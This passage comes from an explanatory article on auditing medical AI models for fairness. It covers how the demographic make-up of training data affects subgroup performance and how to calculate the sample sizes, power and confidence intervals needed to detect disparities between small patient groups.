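One proposed explanation for the gap was that X-rays of women are harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes how the shadow of the breast can hide a lung abnormality from both radiologists and models. Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cutting off the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also tested models for collapsed lung across datasets, and a large gap between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. For that disease at least, the gap seems to come largely from the NIH test data, perhaps from wrong labels, so changing the training mix would not remove it.

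### Varying sex and race in cardiac MRI data

*A systematic study of race and sex bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2022) varied race as well as sex. Its models outline the heart's chambers and muscle on an MRI scan, a task called segmentation. Accuracy is usually measured by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

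The scans came from UK Biobank volunteers without heart disease, and all four imaging centres followed the same protocol. Each training set had 176 people. Each test set had 84, half from each of the groups being compared. Lee and colleagues varied one characteristic from 0% to 100% of the training set and kept the other evenly split. The table gives median Dice scores for four of the five mixes.

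| Share of first-named group in training | Women / men | Black / White | Asian / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.955 / 0.954 | 0.924 / 0.953 | 0.912 / 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.957 / 0.963 | 0.956 / 0.954 | 0.955 / 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.957 / 0.959 | 0.964 / 0.952 | 0.972 / 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.970 / 0.928 | 0.974 / 0.913 |

Sex made no significant difference. A model trained only on men's hearts outlined women's hearts as accurately as men's, which is the harmless case described above. Race did matter, and most of the benefit of including Black people came from the first 44. Replacing 44 of the 176 White people with Black people raised the score for Black people from 0.924 to 0.956 and did not change the score for White people. Replacing another 44 raised the score for Black people by only 0.008 more.

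With balanced training data, the models did better on Black and Asian people than on White people. Performance was equal when Black or Asian people made up about 25% of the data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the White volunteers' hearts may vary more and so be harder to outline. They also say that a factor other than race, which they could not identify, may explain the pattern.

The clinical importance of this is unclear. Doctors use these outlines to calculate the heart's volume and ejection fraction, the share of blood it pumps out with each beat. Errors in those measurements showed no clear trend with the training mix, even where Dice scores showed one.

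### Newer experiments

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that models perform worse for a group with a small share of the training data. Raumanns and colleagues come closest to confirming it for sex. They took 35,884 images of skin lesions, one per patient, from a public archive and used an optimisation method to assemble training sets with exact proportions of women and men. The models classified lesions as benign or malignant. On balanced test data, they performed best for each sex when trained on that sex, and adding men to the training data improved performance for men even where women were the majority. The researchers also varied the mix of ages, but performance was highest for the youngest patients at every mix, so the age gap must have some other cause.

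*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024) reports that a model outlined women's kidneys in abdominal CT scans better after training on men than after training on women. The men's organs varied more in volume, which may have prepared the model for a wider range of shapes. Balanced training data does not guarantee equal results. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a gap in favour of women, although its training data, according to Raumanns and colleagues, had equal numbers of both sexes.

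Alloula and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They varied the mix of training data by a range of characteristics, in steps of 10 percentage points, while keeping the total amount constant. Raising a group's share from 0% to 100% changed accuracy by 0 to 14 points. The groups that gained most were not consistently the rare ones or those for whom the model initially performed worst. For the two large X-ray models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

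These results don't justify ignoring who is in a hospital's data. In the main experiments, Alloula and colleagues first trained a model on a random sample of everyone, then retrained only its last layer on the altered mix. Even a model retrained on data with no women had therefore already learned from many women in the first stage. When they trained whole networks, the loss was up to ten times as sensitive to the mix. They also compared White patients with all others combined, so a null result for that division can't rule out effects on individual groups within "others".

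In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three language models to assign diagnosis codes to 331,794 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They left the mix of patients unchanged and compared groups defined by sex, age, race and insurance, checking whether a group's results tracked its share of the data or how much its diagnoses differed from those of all patients. For the best model, sensitivity (the share of recorded codes that it found) had a correlation of −0.79 with the difference in diagnoses and only 0.22 with the group's share of the data. The model found 71% of the codes for patients over 90, who made up 3% of the data, but 37% for those aged 18 to 29, who made up 7%.

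Jones and colleagues conclude that a group's similarity to the majority may matter more than its size. This is plausible for age, but their evidence for race is thin. The youngest adults' diagnoses differed by far the most from the average, while every racial group's were close to it. Across ten groups defined by race and sex together, the correlation between sensitivity and difference in diagnoses was 0.22, which was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the one their conclusion predicts. The weak correlation between sensitivity and a group's share of the data is also little evidence, because with only 16 data points a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be significant.

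A group's share of the training data is thus a poor predictor of how well a model will work for that group. A small share is a reason to test the model on that group, but the model may perform well or poorly.

### Imprecise risks for small groups

A model that is right on average can still predict risk unreliably for patients from small groups. Training on another sample of the same size would produce a somewhat different model, and some patients' predicted risks would change a great deal. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated this by building 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 people. For one person with a true risk of 50%, predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. In a subgroup that made up nearly a third of the population, the average predicted risk mostly ranged from 10% to 30% across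 the models.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, provide a way to anticipate this before building the model. The researcher chooses the main predictors, describes how they occur together in the patient population, and assumes a model that links them to the outcome. From these the method calculates how much an average patient would reveal about each coefficient, in the form of a matrix, I, called Fisher's unit information. For a patient with predictor values x and a training set of n people,

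variance of the predicted log odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

where the log odds are the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. The variance falls as n grows, and for a given n it is high for patients with a rare combination of values. In an example on diabetic foot ulcers, 453 participants meet the usual minimum, yet people with one rare combination would have a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. Getting everyone's interval down to 10 points would take 9,126 participants.

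Another example uses 20,413 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 72% are White, 8% Black and 2% Asian. Acute kidney injury, the outcome being predicted, developed within 48 hours in 17% of them. With all these patients, the expected intervals around individual risk estimates are on average less than 3 percentage points wide. The usual formula for a minimum sample size, which ensures a precise overall risk and limits overfitting, gives only 511. A sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and the average interval would be 17 points wide. Someone with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval from 10% to 40%.

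Riley and colleagues found that, when ethnicity is not a predictor, the average width is 17 points for both Asian and White patients, even though only 13 patients are Asian. The model uses the same coefficients for everyone, and the White patients' data determine them. When ethnicity is a predictor, the recommended minimum rises to 795 patients, and the expected results at that size are as follows.

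| Group | Average width of 95% interval | Average chance of falling on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 35 points | 19% |
| Everyone | 17 points | 11% |

A rough calculation shows that the 35 points come from the small number of Asian patients. Among 795 patients, about 20 would be Asian, and the model can estimate the coefficient for Asian ethnicity only from them. If their risk is 17%, the coefficient's standard error is about 1 / √(20 × 0.17 × 0.83), or 0.6 on the log-odds scale. For a patient with a risk of 20%, this error alone produces an interval from about 7% to 45%.

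Leaving ethnicity out of the model can bias its risk estimates. The formula assumes the model is correct, so the equal interval widths can be trusted only if the predictors predict risk in the same way in every group. If they do not, Asian patients get a narrow interval in the wrong place, a problem similar to that of the blood-marker coefficient of 1.95. Developers with few patients from a group must therefore choose between noisy risk estimates for that group and possibly biased ones, unless they can get data from more of its patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to outcomes with a time horizon, such as the recurrence of breast cancer within five years.

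### Variation between training runs

Some variation remains even when the data stay the same, because training a neural network involves chance. The computer draws random starting values, shuffles the order of the patients and often alters images at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Retraining with a different seed gives a model that performs similarly overall but makes some of its mistakes on different patients.

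Sensitivity varies more between runs in small groups. Suppose two runs classify one in ten positives differently, and neither run is better overall. For the 170 White positives in the earlier worked example, that means about 17 differences, which mostly cancel out and typically leave a gap of 2.4 points in sensitivity. For the ten Black positives, it means about one difference, which shifts sensitivity by 10 points.

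The experiments above mostly changed the data split along with the seed, so they do not isolate the seed's effect. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who give a margin of error for each result. Their best model has an overall sensitivity of 60.4%, plus or minus 3.4 points. Varying only the choice of patients would give a far smaller margin on a test set of some 33,000 summaries, so most of the 3.4 points probably reflects differences between training runs. For GatorTron, another of their models, the margin is 0.6 points for White patients and 1.3 for Asian patients.

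A single run per training mix is weak evidence about the effect of that mix. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging five networks for each mix, but they did not repeat the whole procedure. A developer who compares two training methods by their results for a small group needs several runs of each, or may choose one only because it happened to get a better random seed.

### When the test data have the same imbalance

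A random split can hide a model's bias because it gives the training and test data nearly the same mix of groups. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this outside medicine, using networks trained to compare a photo with a gallery of other photos and pick the closest match. When nine out of ten people in the training data were men, the model misidentified women 2.7 times as often as men on a balanced gallery, but only about 1.5 times as often on a gallery with the same nine-to-one mix as the training data. By the second measure, it looked fairer than a model trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, which had a ratio of 1.6.

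These models rarely confuse a woman with a man, so in a gallery with few women, a photo of a woman has few wrong candidates to match. This makes the task easier for the group that the model handles worst. The effect depends on the kind of imbalance. When Cherepanova and colleagues kept the numbers of people equal but gave each man four times as many photos, women had fewer correct photos to match. The matched test then exaggerated the bias, and the ratio rose from 3.2 on balanced data to 6.0.

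A medical system that searches an archive for similar cases could have the same flaw. Most clinical models score each patient separately, so adding or removing other patients from the test set does not change anyone's score, and a subgroup's sensitivity stays the same on average. A matched split can still hide bias in these models, but only when it has too few positive cases from the rare group to detect it.

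## How large a disparity the test set can detect

Before running a model on a test set, an evaluator can calculate which disparities the test set can detect. This requires only the number of positives and negatives in each subgroup and a rough guess at the model's performance.

### The standard error of a gap in sensitivity

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of s in some subgroup. Score each positive patient 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it does not. A score like this has a variance of s(1 − s). The observed sensitivity is the average score over all the subgroup's positives, and averaging divides the variance by their number. The standard error is the square root of the result:

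standard error = √(s(1 − s) / positives)

In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, with a true sensitivity of 0.80 in every group, this gives √(0.16 / 170) = 0.031 for White patients and √(0.16 / 10) = 0.126 for Black patients. The two groups consist of different people, so their chance errors are independent and the variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(0.031² + 0.126²) = 0.130

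Nearly all of this 13-percentage-point standard error comes from the ten Black positives. With unlimited White positives, the first term would vanish, but the standard error would still be 0.126.

### The minimum detectable difference

A conventional test at the 5% level reports a disparity when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 25.5 points here. If the true gap were exactly 25.5 points, the observed gap would exceed that mark only about half the time. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

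(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.130 = 0.36

This test set could be expected to reveal a disparity only if it were as large as 36 points, with the model detecting 80% of sick White patients but 44% of sick Black patients. With 100 positives in each group, a gap of 16 points would be enough. The table gives approximate values for other sizes, again with a sensitivity of about 80%.

| Positives in the smaller group | Detectable gap with 170 positives in the larger group | Detectable gap with unlimited positives in the larger group |
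|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 points | 35 points |
| 25 | 24 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 11 points |
| 170 | 12 points | 9 points |

Adding majority patients helps detect a disparity once the smaller group is reasonably large, but it helps very little when that group has only ten patients. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving the detectable gap requires four times as many positives in both groups.

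False positive rates are easier to compare because there are more negatives. With 90 Black and 1,530 White negatives and an FPR of about 10%, the minimum detectable difference is 9 percentage points. That is still a large disparity, since a rise from 10% to 19% nearly doubles the false alarms.

Low power also distorts the disparities that an audit does find. In the 2,000-patient example, an observed gap in sensitivity must be at least 25 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 10 points, any significant result in the right direction is at least 2.5 times too large.

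### An exact check for ten positives

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve, which is smooth, but a sensitivity based on ten patients can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. The calculation above also does not account for the increase in standard error as the true sensitivity falls from 80% towards 50%.

With so few positives, it is better to use exact binomial probabilities. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the White sensitivity is known to be 80%. If the true Black sensitivity is also 80%, the model will catch five or fewer of ten sick Black patients 3.3% of the time, and four or fewer 0.6% of the time. A test that allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction can therefore detect a disparity only when the model catches four or fewer. If the true Black sensitivity is 44%, this happens 53% of the time, so the test has 53% power instead of the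 expected 80%. Power reaches 80% only when the true Black sensitivity falls to about 33%, a gap of 47 points.

Some exact tests are less strict. They use the whole 5% on this side because no result in the other direction could ever be significant. Five out of ten is then enough to count as a disparity, which lowers the detectable gap to about 38 points. Even so, ten positives can reveal only a drastic failure with any of these tests.

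### Groups too small for any result to be significant

When a group is too small, even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They compare how often a model makes unfavourable predictions for members of a group and for everyone else. If half of all predictions are unfavourable, at least nine of the predictions for a group of ten must be unfavourable to show a significant disadvantage. If 30% of all predictions are unfavourable, six are enough.

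If 90% of all predictions are unfavourable, a group needs at least 35 members before an excess of unfavourable predictions can be detected, and at that size every member must get one. A group of 35 that the model treats like everyone else would get only unfavourable predictions in about one sample in 40 (0.9^35 ≈ 0.025), and a smaller group would do so more often. Ferrara and colleagues describe groups below this limit as being in a "no-power" zone.

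Every member of a group counts towards that limit because everyone gets a prediction, but only the positives count for sensitivity. The next table repeats the exact calculation for subgroups of different sizes, with the sensitivity for everyone else fixed at 80% and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction.

| Positives in the subgroup | Most the model can catch for the shortfall to be significant | Chance of detecting a true sensitivity of 60% |
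|---|---|---|
| 2 | No result is low enough | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 4 | 17% |
| 20 | 11 | 40% |
| 50 | 33 | 84% |
| 100 | 71 | 99% |

A model that misses both of a subgroup's two positives could easily have done so by chance, since this happens 4% of the time at a sensitivity of 80%. Three positives are enough to pass the resolution limit, but a test on them would still miss a 20-point gap 94% of the time. Clearing the limit is thus a very low bar. (The term has a second use: Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applies it to the smallest disparity that is detectable at a given group size.)

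Showing that a model works better in the subgroup takes more cases than showing that it works worse. If sensitivity elsewhere is 80%, the subgroup needs at least 17 positives, all detected, for its sensitivity to be significantly higher. If the FPR elsewhere is 10%, the subgroup needs at least 36 negatives, with no false positives, for its FPR to be significantly lower.

### How many patients an audit needs

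An evaluator who is still planning the data collection can run the calculation in reverse, from the gap to the number of patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. In slightly simplified notation, it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ₁² / p₁ + σ₂² / (1 − p₁)) / (τ − t)²

Suppose that the evaluator wants to detect a sensitivity of 0.85 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2, and counts only positives.

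| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Total sample for both groups | To be calculated |
| z₁ | Cutoff of the test, in standard errors | 1.96 for the 5% level |
| z₂ | Extra allowance for power | 0.84 for 80% |
| σ₁², σ₂² | Variance that one sampled person contributes, in each group | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| p₁ | Share of the sample from group 1 | 0.5 if the groups are equal |
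| τ | True gap that the audit should detect | 0.10 |
| t | Largest gap that the evaluator tolerates | 0 |

With equal groups, n = 7.85 × (0.255 + 0.375) / 0.01, or about 494 positives. Each group needs 247.

Equal groups are rare in hospital data. If group 2 makes up 5% of a random sample, p₁ is 0.95 and the bracket becomes 0.1275 / 0.95 + 0.1875 / 0.05 = 3.88, more than six times as large as before. The audit then needs about 3,050 positives in all. At a prevalence of 10%, that means about 30,500 patients, or 15 times as many as in the running example. Only about 152 of the positives would come from the minority. The other 2,900 are included mostly because the sample is random. Even unlimited majority data would only reduce the number of minority positives needed from about 152 to 147, so adding more majority patients would barely help.

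The tolerance t has a large effect on the required sample size. If an evaluator accepts gaps of up to 5 points, showing that a true gap of 10 points exceeds this tolerance requires 989 positives in each of two equal groups. This is four times the number needed with zero tolerance, because the tolerance halves the difference that is squared in the denominator.

Singh and colleagues test for a gap in only one direction, with group 2 at a disadvantage, but their formula uses 1.96, the cutoff for a two-sided test at the 5% level. A one-sided test at that level would use 1.645, and 195 positives per group would be enough. Keeping 1.96 is safer, since an evaluator often cannot tell in advance which group the model serves worse.

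The choice of τ matters even more. Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. They set τ to the gap between White and Black people that they had observed in their test data. For sensitivity, that gap was 11 points (0.79 against 0.68), and the formula gives a sample of 1,379 people. For negative predictive value, the share of people predicted to earn $50,000 or less who actually do, the gap was 0.3 points, and the formula gives 846,671. They warn that these numbers are only illustrations. A clinical audit should not be planned this way, because an observed gap is partly chance and a gap of 0.3 points may not be worth detecting. It makes more sense to set τ to the smallest gap that would matter to patients.

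### Dividing the sample between groups

If the evaluator can choose whom to recruit, the most efficient value of p₁ is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂), which survey statisticians call the Neyman allocation. It takes more people from the group whose results vary more from person to person, because estimating that group's average with the same precision requires more observations.

In the example above, the best p₁ is 0.357 / (0.357 + 0.433) = 0.45, or about 221 positives from group 1 and 269 from group 2. This reduces the total only from 494 to 490, which hardly justifies the effort. The allocation matters more when the sensitivities are far apart. For sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.75, the best allocation takes only a third of the positives from the group with the higher sensitivity and reduces the total from 92 to 83.

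The split between groups also matters when the disease is rarer in one group and the evaluator recruits patients without knowing who has it. The variance per patient is then s(1 − s) divided by the prevalence, because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, s. If the prevalence were 10% in group 1 and 5% in group 2, with sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75, group 2 should supply 63% of the patients, about 4,660 out of 7,380.

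None of this applies to a dataset that already exists. There, the evaluator should simply use every minority positive available.

### Positive predictive value

The formula works for other performance measures if the evaluator puts in the right variances. Singh and colleagues list these variances in a table, but two of the entries appear to be misprints. The entry for positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, contains sensitivity in place of PPV. The entry for negative predictive value (NPV) contains specificity in place of NPV.

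The correct variance follows from the same reasoning as for sensitivity. If the evaluator samples n patients from a group and the model flags a share f of them, there are nf flagged patients. Each of them has the disease with a probability equal to the PPV, so the observed PPV has a variance of PPV(1 − PPV) / (nf). The sample size formula needs the variance for one sampled patient, which is n times as large:

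σ² = PPV(1 − PPV) / f

For negative predictive value (NPV), the same steps give NPV(1 − NPV) / (1 − f). The standard errors in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) agree with both results.

Among the 100 Black patients in the running example, the model would typically flag eight of the ten positives and nine of the 90 negatives, so f is 0.17 and the PPV is 8/17, or 47%. The correct variance is 1.47, but the printed formula gives 0.94. An evaluator who used the printed formula with these values would collect about a third fewer patients than needed.

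### AUROC

The AUROC is harder, because the pairs of positives and negatives overlap. The usual formula for its standard error dates from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. If A is the true AUROC, and a group has n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, then

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A).

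For the ten Black positives and 90 Black negatives, with an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 0.24 and 6.33. Dividing their sum by 900 gives 0.0075, so the standard error is 0.086. The White group's standard error is 0.021. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.089, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.25. If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 for White patients, its AUROC for Black patients would have to be as low as 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, for the test set to detect the disparity.

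For planning, many researchers use Robert Newcombe's variant of the Hanley–McNeil formula, which replaces both n₊ − 1 and n₋ − 1 with N/2 − 1, where N is the total sample size. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (Shah, De Wolf and colleagues, 2026) rearranges this variant to give the number of patients directly. For an AUROC of 0.80, a prevalence of 10% and a 95% interval 0.1 wide, it gives about 840 patients per subgroup, including 84 positives. The original formula gives 1,140 patients, including 114 positives. The two formulas agree when positives and negatives are equally common. When positives are scarce, as in most subgroups, the original is the more cautious choice.

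### Intervals for small proportions

The simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed value in place of the true one. If the model detects eight of ten positives, the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If it detects all ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten patients can't prove that the model never misses anyone.

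The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a standard error from each possible true sensitivity instead of from the observed one. It includes every value whose distance from the observed sensitivity is at most 1.96 times the standard error calculated from that value. For ten out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. With ten positives and a true sensitivity of 80%, exact calculation gives a coverage of 89% for the Wald interval and 97% for the Wilson interval. Whittle and colleagues suggest another replacement for Wald, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before calculating the interval. For eight out of ten, it runs from 48% to 95%, almost the same as Wilson. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications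 to Large Language Models* (2026), the Agresti–Coull interval's coverage stayed around or above 95% even for small samples and extreme proportions. The Wald interval's coverage was often only about 92.5% in samples below 50, even at moderate proportions of 50% to 70%.

The bootstrap, the redrawing method behind the TMED-2 intervals, is popular because it works for almost any measure. In its most common form, the percentile bootstrap, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results from all the redraws. But the redraws can't include kinds of cases that are missing from a small dataset. If the model caught all ten positives, every redraw will contain only caught positives, and the interval will again have no width.

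André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested the common methods for computing confidence intervals. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and eye scans, and of another 19 on each of 12 tasks in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. For each of the 456 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew artificial test sets of various sizes from it, usually 10,000 per size, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value.

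With test sets of ten cases, median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skew. The Wald interval did badly, as expected. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", contained the true value more than 95% of the time because it was wider than necessary. Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap was meaningful only below about 25 cases. Even with a good method, the typical interval for a classification measure was about 50 points wide with ten cases, and narrowing it to 10 points took around 250 cases.

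Some of André and colleagues' results bear directly on demographic subgroups, although they did not study them. Most of the intervals with unusually poor coverage came from imbalanced test sets. For the percentile bootstrap with 50 cases, imbalanced test sets accounted for all the failures for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy also needed about 150 cases to reach 94% coverage, compared with 50 for plain accuracy, because it depends on the rarest class. A small subgroup with few positives is also an imbalanced test set, so an evaluator should not assume that a method that usually works for 50 cases will work for a subgroup of 50.

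### Intervals for the AUROC in small groups

Most software calculates AUROC intervals with DeLong's method. It finds the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative, and estimates the standard error from how much these shares vary. With few positives, there are too few shares to measure their variation well. If every positive scores above every negative, all the shares equal 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The percentile bootstrap gives the same interval in this case if it leaves out redraws that lack positives or negatives.

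Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox therefore switches to Newcombe's method when a group has 50 or fewer patients or an AUROC of exactly 1. Like Wilson's interval, Newcombe's method calculates the standard error at each candidate value instead of at the estimate. For perfect separation of ten positives from 90 negatives, it gives a range of 0.89 to 1. With two positives and two negatives, a group about as small as those in TMED-2, the range is 0.39 to 1.

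Newcombe's ranges assume a typical distribution of scores, which can make them too narrow. If a quarter of sick patients score below every healthy patient, perhaps because they have an unusual form of the disease, and the rest score above every healthy patient, the true AUROC is 0.75. But a sample of ten sick patients would include none of the low-scoring patients 5.6% of the time, and the model would then appear perfect.

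*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* (2026) presents a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. It reports perfect separation (an AUROC of 1.000) for the 22 patients under 16, but only two of them were non-responders, and Newcombe's method gives an interval from 0.58 to 1. The model flagged neither non-responder at its decision threshold, so its sensitivity for this group was zero. It identified ten of the 19 male non-responders and four of the six female non-responders, and the Wilson intervals for sensitivity are 32% to 73% and 30% to 90%. The paper calls the subgroup analysis exploratory and draws no firm conclusions about fairness from it.

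It is less clear how many positives DeLong and the bootstrap need. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) tested AUROC intervals for credit scoring, where the positives are borrowers who default. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with 20 or fewer defaulters. Intervals based on a normal approximation did better, but their coverage was below 95% with 15 or fewer. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) obtained accurate intervals with about 60 patients in total by combining DeLong's standard error with a logit transformation, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. The transformation does not help when separation is perfect, because the AUROC is then 1 and its logit is infinite.

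### Guidance on sample size for validation

An early rule of thumb for testing a clinical model on new patients was to include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended these numbers in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, after testing six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. With 100 patients who have the outcome and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 16 percentage points wide.

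Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, now advise against relying on such rules, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend choosing an acceptable interval width for each important measure, calculating the sample size each one needs, and using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. Estimating its AUROC with an interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Assessing calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones, requires 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate. If only 100 patients deteriorated, the observed risks at a given predicted risk would typically vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one sample to another.

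The article's main text does not apply the calculation to subgroups, and Collins and colleagues, in an earlier part of the same series, do not say how large a sample is "large enough" for evaluating them. An evaluator can still estimate the sample size by treating each subgroup as a separate validation study. If a subgroup needs 949 patients and makes up 5% of the population, a random sample must include about 19,000 patients. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest intervals no more than 10 points wide for threshold-based measures. At a sensitivity of 80%, this requires 246 positives per subgroup, close to the 250 cases that André and colleagues found for classification in general. For a 5% subgroup with a prevalence of 10%, the random sample would need about 49,000 patients.

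*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) presents a method that lets researchers set precision targets for minority subgroups as well as for the whole sample. The method also accounts for uncertainty about how well the model will perform, which is useful for groups on which nobody has tested the model.

Most subgroup audits use data that already exist, so the evaluator cannot choose the sample size. In that case, Riley and colleagues recommend calculating how wide the confidence intervals will be before deciding whether to use the dataset. *Integration of clinical and proteomic risk factors enhances prognostic modelling* (2026) reports a check of this kind for models that predict complications of type 2 diabetes. The researchers had trained the models on people of European ancestry and wanted to know whether the models worked for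 people of other ancestries. They estimated that an adequate validation would need 476 people for complications in large blood vessels and 471 for those in small ones. Their test sets included 80 people of Asian ancestry and 54 of African ancestry, so they labelled the comparison exploratory.

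## Testing a disparity between subgroups of unequal size

A model's measured performance on a test set nearly always differs between subgroups. This difference is hard to interpret with several popular measures, because they can give unequal values even when the model works equally well in both subgroups.

### Measures that change with prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two subgroups of 1,000 patients each. One subgroup has 100 positives and the other has 20. The model flags 80 positives and 90 negatives in the first, and 16 positives and 98 negatives in the second.

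| Measure | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 47% | 14% |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 8 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, or 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity). The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the model's flags and the diagnoses. Both drop along with the PPV, which is lower in the second subgroup because it has fewer sick patients, and therefore fewer correct alarms and slightly more false ones. Balanced accuracy (here the average of sensitivity and specificity) and the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by FPR) stay the same. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide that works through constructed examples, groups these measures the same way.

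The difference in PPV is real and matters to a patient the model has flagged, but it is not evidence that the model detects the disease less well in the second subgroup.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity over all thresholds, has the same problem. A model that scores patients at random gets an area about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.10 in one subgroup and 0.02 in the other. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen includes a rescaled version, the precision-recall-gain curve, which replaces PPV with (PPV − prevalence) / ((1 − prevalence) × PPV). The result is 0.875 in both subgroups above. The curve also rescales sensitivity, and the rescaled values differ slightly (0.97 and 0.99). The area starts at the point where sensitivity equals prevalence, which may not exist in a small sample. If the highest-scoring patient is one of five positives, the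 first defined point is at a sensitivity of 20%. The toolbox therefore also offers the area over a shorter range.

Evaluators still compare F1 between groups. *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark of models that detect cancer in scans, reports noticeably lower F1 scores for Black and White patients than for Asian patients, and much lower scores for patients aged 40 or under. According to its appendix, tumour prevalence also differs significantly between such subgroups. F1 depends on prevalence, so some of these gaps would appear even if the models worked equally well for everyone. *BenchX* recommends a "balanced" AUROC that gives positives and negatives equal weight, but the balancing has no effect because AUROC always compares one positive with one negative.

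*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives other reasons to avoid F1. Of the 32 measures it checked, F1 was the only one that lacked both of these properties: correct risk estimates produce the best expected value, and the measure clearly reflects either statistical performance or the consequences of wrong decisions.

Sensitivity and FPR at a stated threshold, and the AUROC, are safer for comparing subgroups, but they can still differ for reasons unrelated to how the model treats a group. For example, if Black patients reach the hospital at a later stage of disease, their disease may be easier to see, which would raise the model's sensitivity for them.

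### Calibration error and sample size

The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk across the bins. The integrated calibration index does the same with a smooth curve instead of bins.

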